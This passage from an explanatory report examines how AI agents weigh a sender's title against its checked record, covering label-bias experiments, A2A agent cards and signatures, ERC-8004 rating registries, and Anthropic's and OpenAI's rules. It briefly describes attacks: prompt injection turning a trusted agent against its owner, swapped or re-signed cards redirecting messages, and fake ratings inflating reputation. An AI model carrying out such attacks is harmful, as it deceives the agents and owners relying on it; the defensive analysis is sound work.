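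Then they showed the models ten past predictions by an expert, such as a cardiologist, and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One had made nine correct predictions and the other five. Each model had to bet $100 on which would do better next. In the counting model, the one with nine correct predictions is about 97% likely to be more reliable than the other, so the models should have bet on the one with the better record nearly every time.

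The models often bet on the worse predictor. Their ratings would suggest a bias toward the human, but their bets favored the algorithm. When the task was to predict students' performance, the human was the better predictor in half the trials, yet the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time. They must therefore have chosen the algorithm in at least about 40% of the trials where the human was better. Their preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, with no clear choice in the rest. Smaller models were more likely to bet on the algorithm when it was worse.

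A label can therefore distort how a model uses a record even when the model can see the outcomes, and asking the model whom it trusts may not reveal the direction of the distortion. These results are from models available in mid-2024, and Bo and colleagues repeated the test on six newer ones in January 2026, so current models may not share the preference for algorithms.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested the influence of group labels against that of individual records in newer models. Agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold and could keep ten points or share them with others. Each agent read a history of ten rounds in which people generally favoured their own group. But one member of the agent's own group had always given it 0 to 2 points out of 10, while one outsider had given it 8 to 10. The agent then divided points between those two.

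Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy member of their own group, by an average of 1.3 points for GPT-4o and 8.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The four smallest models did the opposite. The final choice in this test showed the candidates' names but not their groups. When it showed both, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went back to slightly favouring their own side. With strangers, who had no individual record, most models went by the group label. The stronger models treated the label as a default that a record could override, which is roughly how a receiver should treat a title. However, the records covered only generosity, which doesn't establish that a sender's claims are reliable.

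No published experiment seems to have tested the coordinator's exact problem, in which the agent with the professional title has the worse record when its reports are checked. Tang and Lin note that authority earned through an observed record may carry different weight from stated authority. Bajaj and Tiganj also note that their models had no chance to learn a source's reliability over time.

Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could show a model the twenty checked reports from each agent and tonight's two messages, then move the title from one agent to the other and see how often the decision changed. On this record, the model should trust the unlabelled agent more, because 18 of its 20 reports were correct, compared with 12 of the reviewer's 20. Even if the title implied 95% reliability, it would have to count for more than 60 checked reports before the reviewer deserved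 as much trust.

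## Deployed agent systems and their makers' published rules

The coordinator's company chose the label "senior reviewer" itself. Agents from different companies need another way to introduce themselves, and in 2025 Google launched an open standard for this, the *Agent2Agent protocol* (A2A). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* describes the agents that use it as independent and "potentially opaque", so a receiver may know nothing about how a sender works. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and adoption is early but accelerating.

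### Cards that agents publish about themselves

Each A2A agent has a *card*, a file at a standard web address that other agents read before contacting the agent. According to specification.website, the required fields include the agent's name, description, version, network addresses and skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and tags. None of the standard fields records how often the agent has been right.

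If the senior reviewer belonged to an outside testing firm, its card might list "release review" as a skill in a standard format. The coordinator could learn from this what work the firm offers and how to request it. But the entry would still be stated authority, and no better evidence of reliability than the reviewer's title, because the firm wrote it.

Hu and Rong, in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare cards with five other ways for a protocol to establish trust:

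| Model | What the receiver relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself, such as a card | Nobody has checked it |
| Brief | A credential signed by an issuer | It can lag behind the agent's behaviour |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | It is expensive and works only for tasks that software can check |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Somebody has to detect the misbehaviour |
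| Reputation | Ratings from other agents and users | Raters can lie or collude, and newcomers have no ratings |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | They can make the agent less useful, and it may escape them |

The six do not include the receiver's own record. Hu and Rong mention TRAVOS, in which each agent keeps such a record, but they treat reputation as something a community builds. This may be partly because a protocol standardizes what agents send one another, and the receiver never has to send its private record.

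A2A makes a private record easier to organize. The coordinator could file each checked report under the sender's skill identifier, which would give it a separate count for each skill. But the sender's developer decides how much work each skill covers. If "release review" covers both load tests and config files, the coordinator will have to divide the record itself to count them separately.

Hu and Rong give a reason to be careful with any record, private or public. An attacker can turn an agent with an excellent history against its owner in the middle of a job by hiding instructions in text the agent reads (*prompt injection*). Hu and Rong recommend that protocols treat no agent as trusted by default and require proofs and deposits before any high-impact action. Credentials would identify agents, and reputation would be an additional signal.

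This is a good argument against letting a record alone unlock a large payment, but a weaker one against keeping records, because an agent that attackers often fool will accumulate errors like any other unreliable agent. Proofs also cannot replace judgment in a case like the coordinator's. The reviewer might prove that it ran a test and got a particular result, but that would not show that the test covered the setting that matters tonight.

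### Signatures and credentials

A receiver reads a card before it has any reason to trust the sender. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for developers who build agents with AG2's software, explains that someone who alters the card in transit or substitutes another can redirect the receiver's messages to a different machine, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the real agent lacks. A2A therefore allows the sender to sign its card and the receiver to verify the signature, but both steps are optional.

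According to the Agentic AI Foundation, software checks the signature by first putting the card's fields in a fixed order and removing unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same text. It then fetches the signer's public key and tests whether the signature matches that text, which fails if even one letter of the card has changed.

The signature on an A2A agent card identifies the key and where to fetch it, so an attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one with their own key, and the signature will pass the receiver's verification. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises operators to decide in advance which signers they accept, how they obtain keys, and what happens when someone revokes a key or a card.

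The coordinator can use a valid signature from an accepted signer to verify who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the listed skills are real. It can then record its counts for the sender under the signer's key.

Even then, the model behind the card may have changed. Specification.website advises developers to raise the card's version number when they change its skill identifiers, network address or capabilities, but a new model may not change any of these. A commenter in the discussion of *ERC-8004*, a related standard, objected that neither it nor A2A includes the underlying model in what the agent signs.

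A credential from a third party can carry more information than a signed card. An issuer might certify that an agent passed a security review or belongs to a certain company. Hu and Rong think such credentials work well for first contact, since a language model cannot forge someone else's signature. But a credential is usually all or nothing, and a receiver may apply it to work that the issuer never examined. It can also go out of date. If an issuer certifies the reviewer for a year in January and the testing firm replaces its model in March, the credential stays valid for about ten more months unless someone revokes it. Hu and Rong recommend short lifetimes, reliable revocation and a variety of issuers.

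The receiver's language model should not be the only thing that checks these credentials. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, who designed credentials for agents and identified relying on the model alone as a limitation. Ordinary software can verify a signature exactly and give the model only the result.

### Public feedback registries

A2A provides no ratings. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote in *ERC-8004* that A2A operated within organizational boundaries and assumed trust between the agent requesting work and the agent doing it. They proposed adding public registries on Ethereum, a *blockchain* (a shared ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite), so that agents could choose and deal with each other without an earlier relationship.

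The autumn 2025 version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard has three registries. The first gives each agent a permanent number. The second collects clients' ratings from 0 to 100, with optional tags and a link to further details, which can include proof that the client paid. The third records the results of independent checks, for instance by a validator that repeats the job. Developers choose which of these forms of evidence to use, and the standard suggests more security for tasks with higher stakes, such as a medical diagnosis, than for those with lower stakes, such as ordering a pizza.

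A receiver can look up the number of ratings an agent has and their average, but the average is easy to manipulate without a filter. If an agent has 20 honest ratings averaging 60, and its owner adds 80 ratings of 100 from accounts the owner controls, the average rises to 92. The standard requires the rated agent to sign a permission before a client can rate it, which stops strangers from flooding it with complaints. This doesn't prevent fake praise, because the owner can have the agent sign permissions for those accounts. Ethereum acknowledges that fake reviewers remain possible and expects other services to rate the raters.

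The permission may also block honest criticism. An agent is expected to sign it when accepting a task, but it can set an early expiry date. If the coordinator discovers a month later that a report was false, it may be unable to post a bad rating, although it can still withdraw a good one. Independent checks have a similar weakness, because only the agent's owner or operator can request them. If the owner requests checks only on easy jobs, the agent will get a good score that reveals little about its work on hard ones.

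A receiver can use the registry to consult its own record by limiting the lookup to ratings from raters it chooses, including itself, though the registry's designers mainly intended this feature as protection against spam. If the coordinator had posted 100 for every correct report and 0 for every wrong one, a search limited to its own ratings would return 20 ratings averaging 90 for the unlabelled agent and 20 averaging 60 for the reviewer. From these it could recover the 18 and 12 correct reports and use them in the counting model. Tags would let it separate load tests from config files.

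If the coordinator keeps its record in the registry, the senders could read it and learn which of their reports the coordinator tends to check. The registry's average also gives old ratings the same weight as new ones, so a receiver that wants to discount old reports has to work from the individual ratings. A private database avoids both problems and does not need the sender's permission, so the registry is more useful for finding out about strangers than for keeping this record.

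The agent's number works like a certificate of ownership, and its holder can also transfer it to someone else with the ratings still attached. A buyer could acquire a good record without having earned it. If the coordinator had filed its private counts under that number, they would be equally misleading. The coordinator should therefore watch for transfers as well as for new models.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

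How an agent treats a message it receives depends partly on how its developer trained it to regard other agents. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers agents that are not Claude's principals, such as one negotiating with Claude on behalf of a different person, and its rules apply even to other copies of Claude. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if the agent is courteous in return, but doesn't have to follow its instructions. Claude can treat the agent with suspicion if it clearly turns out to be adversarial or ill-intentioned.

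Another agent's conduct can therefore lower Claude's trust in it. The closest guidance on agents that are unreliable rather than hostile concerns tools and websites. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless clear evidence shows it is faulty, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. By the same standard, a coordinator running on Claude would have good reason to doubt a reviewer with eight errors in twenty reports. But in the passage on other agents, Anthropic does not explain how to keep a record of them or how much weight to give that record relative to a credential.

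Conduct has less effect on whose instructions Claude follows. An *operator*, a company that builds a product on Claude, can lose some of Claude's trust by asking for something clearly harmful, but an outside agent cannot become a principal by behaving well, because that status depends on its role in the conversation. An operator can widen the trust Claude gives to users, for example by telling it to believe their stated occupations, and could presumably do the same for an agent.

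It seems right to tie the authority to give orders to an agent's role. If agents could earn that authority by being accurate, a sender planning to exploit its good record would have even more to gain. But a person then has to decide when a proven agent should direct others, which may be slow in a large team.

Anthropic lets Claude be less wary of messages that ask it to be more careful. Claude should normally be wary of giving more than a user's authority to text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator. But if that text asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, since it would do that for the user anyway. "Hold the release" is also a cautious request, but a night's delay by the coordinator costs $1,000. If cautious requests never needed support, a dishonest sender could impose that cost every night.

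OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the work within both. An outside agent has no place of its own in this order. The 2025 versions treated instructions in tool outputs and quoted text as information, with no authority unless a developer or user delegated it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version, which also lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk. Under these rules, as under Anthropic's, good conduct alone does not give an outside agent's requests the authority of instructions.

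The new version includes much more about a model's history with its user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of its examples. When a user asks for a marketing plan, the model should recall the names of the three restaurants discussed in earlier conversations rather than ask which business the user means. If a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later wants a chocolate dessert, the model should ask once and then place the order if the user confirms. Here the model uses history as a reason to ask and lets the user decide, which is better than how the models in Yang's experiment used it, since they often withheld the letter or changed its meaning.

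In an example closer to trust in another party, a user has authorized the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of up to $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the supplier's bank details. A routine relationship justifies skipping some checks, though not when something suggests that the payment may go to someone else. The same principle would suit two agents that have worked together for months. But the example concerns permission to pay and includes no rule for trusting a sender more or less as its reports prove right or wrong.

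The new version also restricts what a model may pass on. If a user has mentioned a pregnancy in a private conversation and later asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, the model should mention only dietary restrictions. If agents apply this rule to information about each other, they will have less to tell third parties, which protects privacy but makes reputation less informative. A receiving agent's own record of past interactions would then be more valuable, since the agent can use what it learned without repeating it.

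Published rules are also an imperfect guide to how models behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully reflect the new text. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An accurate agent's warning may contradict a senior agent, for example, and the experiments on titles suggest that models may handle this badly.

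### Evidence from agents in use

RNWY's *ERC-8004* reports that more than 24,000 agents joined the registries in the first week after the standard launched on Ethereum's main network. RNWY sells a related identity service, so it benefits if the standard looks successful. The figure also counts only registrations. One owner can register many agents, and an agent can register without ever doing a job or receiving a rating.

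Ratings would be more informative than registrations, but they can differ from outcomes. Suppose an agent's reports are right 80% of the time and its clients notice only half of its errors. If clients give 100 whenever they see nothing wrong and 0 otherwise, the agent's average rating will be 90. A researcher who compared receivers' trust with these ratings could mistake overconfidence for good calibration.

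Researchers would also struggle to tell from such data whether a private history helps. If an agent's tenth job for a client goes better than its first, the client may have learned which partners to trust. But clients may also return to agents that have good public ratings, the agent may have learned what the client wants, or the client may have started giving it easier work. Researchers could not separate these effects without a comparable group of receivers that had no access to their own records.

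Published logs from agent marketplaces and long-running teams distort the apparent rate of misplaced trust, because someone chooses which logs to release. A company may prefer to show successful cooperation, while an outside observer may be more likely to publish a spectacular failure. The logs can still reveal kinds of failure that laboratory tests missed, such as an agent that keeps relying on a partner's record after someone else has taken over the partner's identity.

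Whether private history improves trust decisions among deployed agents is an open question. A company with many coordinators could test this by giving a random half of them access to their own records of each sender. All of them would see the same cards, credentials and public ratings. The company would then check a random sample of reports and compare how well each group's trust matched the results, how much each group spent on checks, and how much it lost by acting on false reports. The test would have to run long enough for some senders to change models, because that is when old records are most likely to mislead a receiver.
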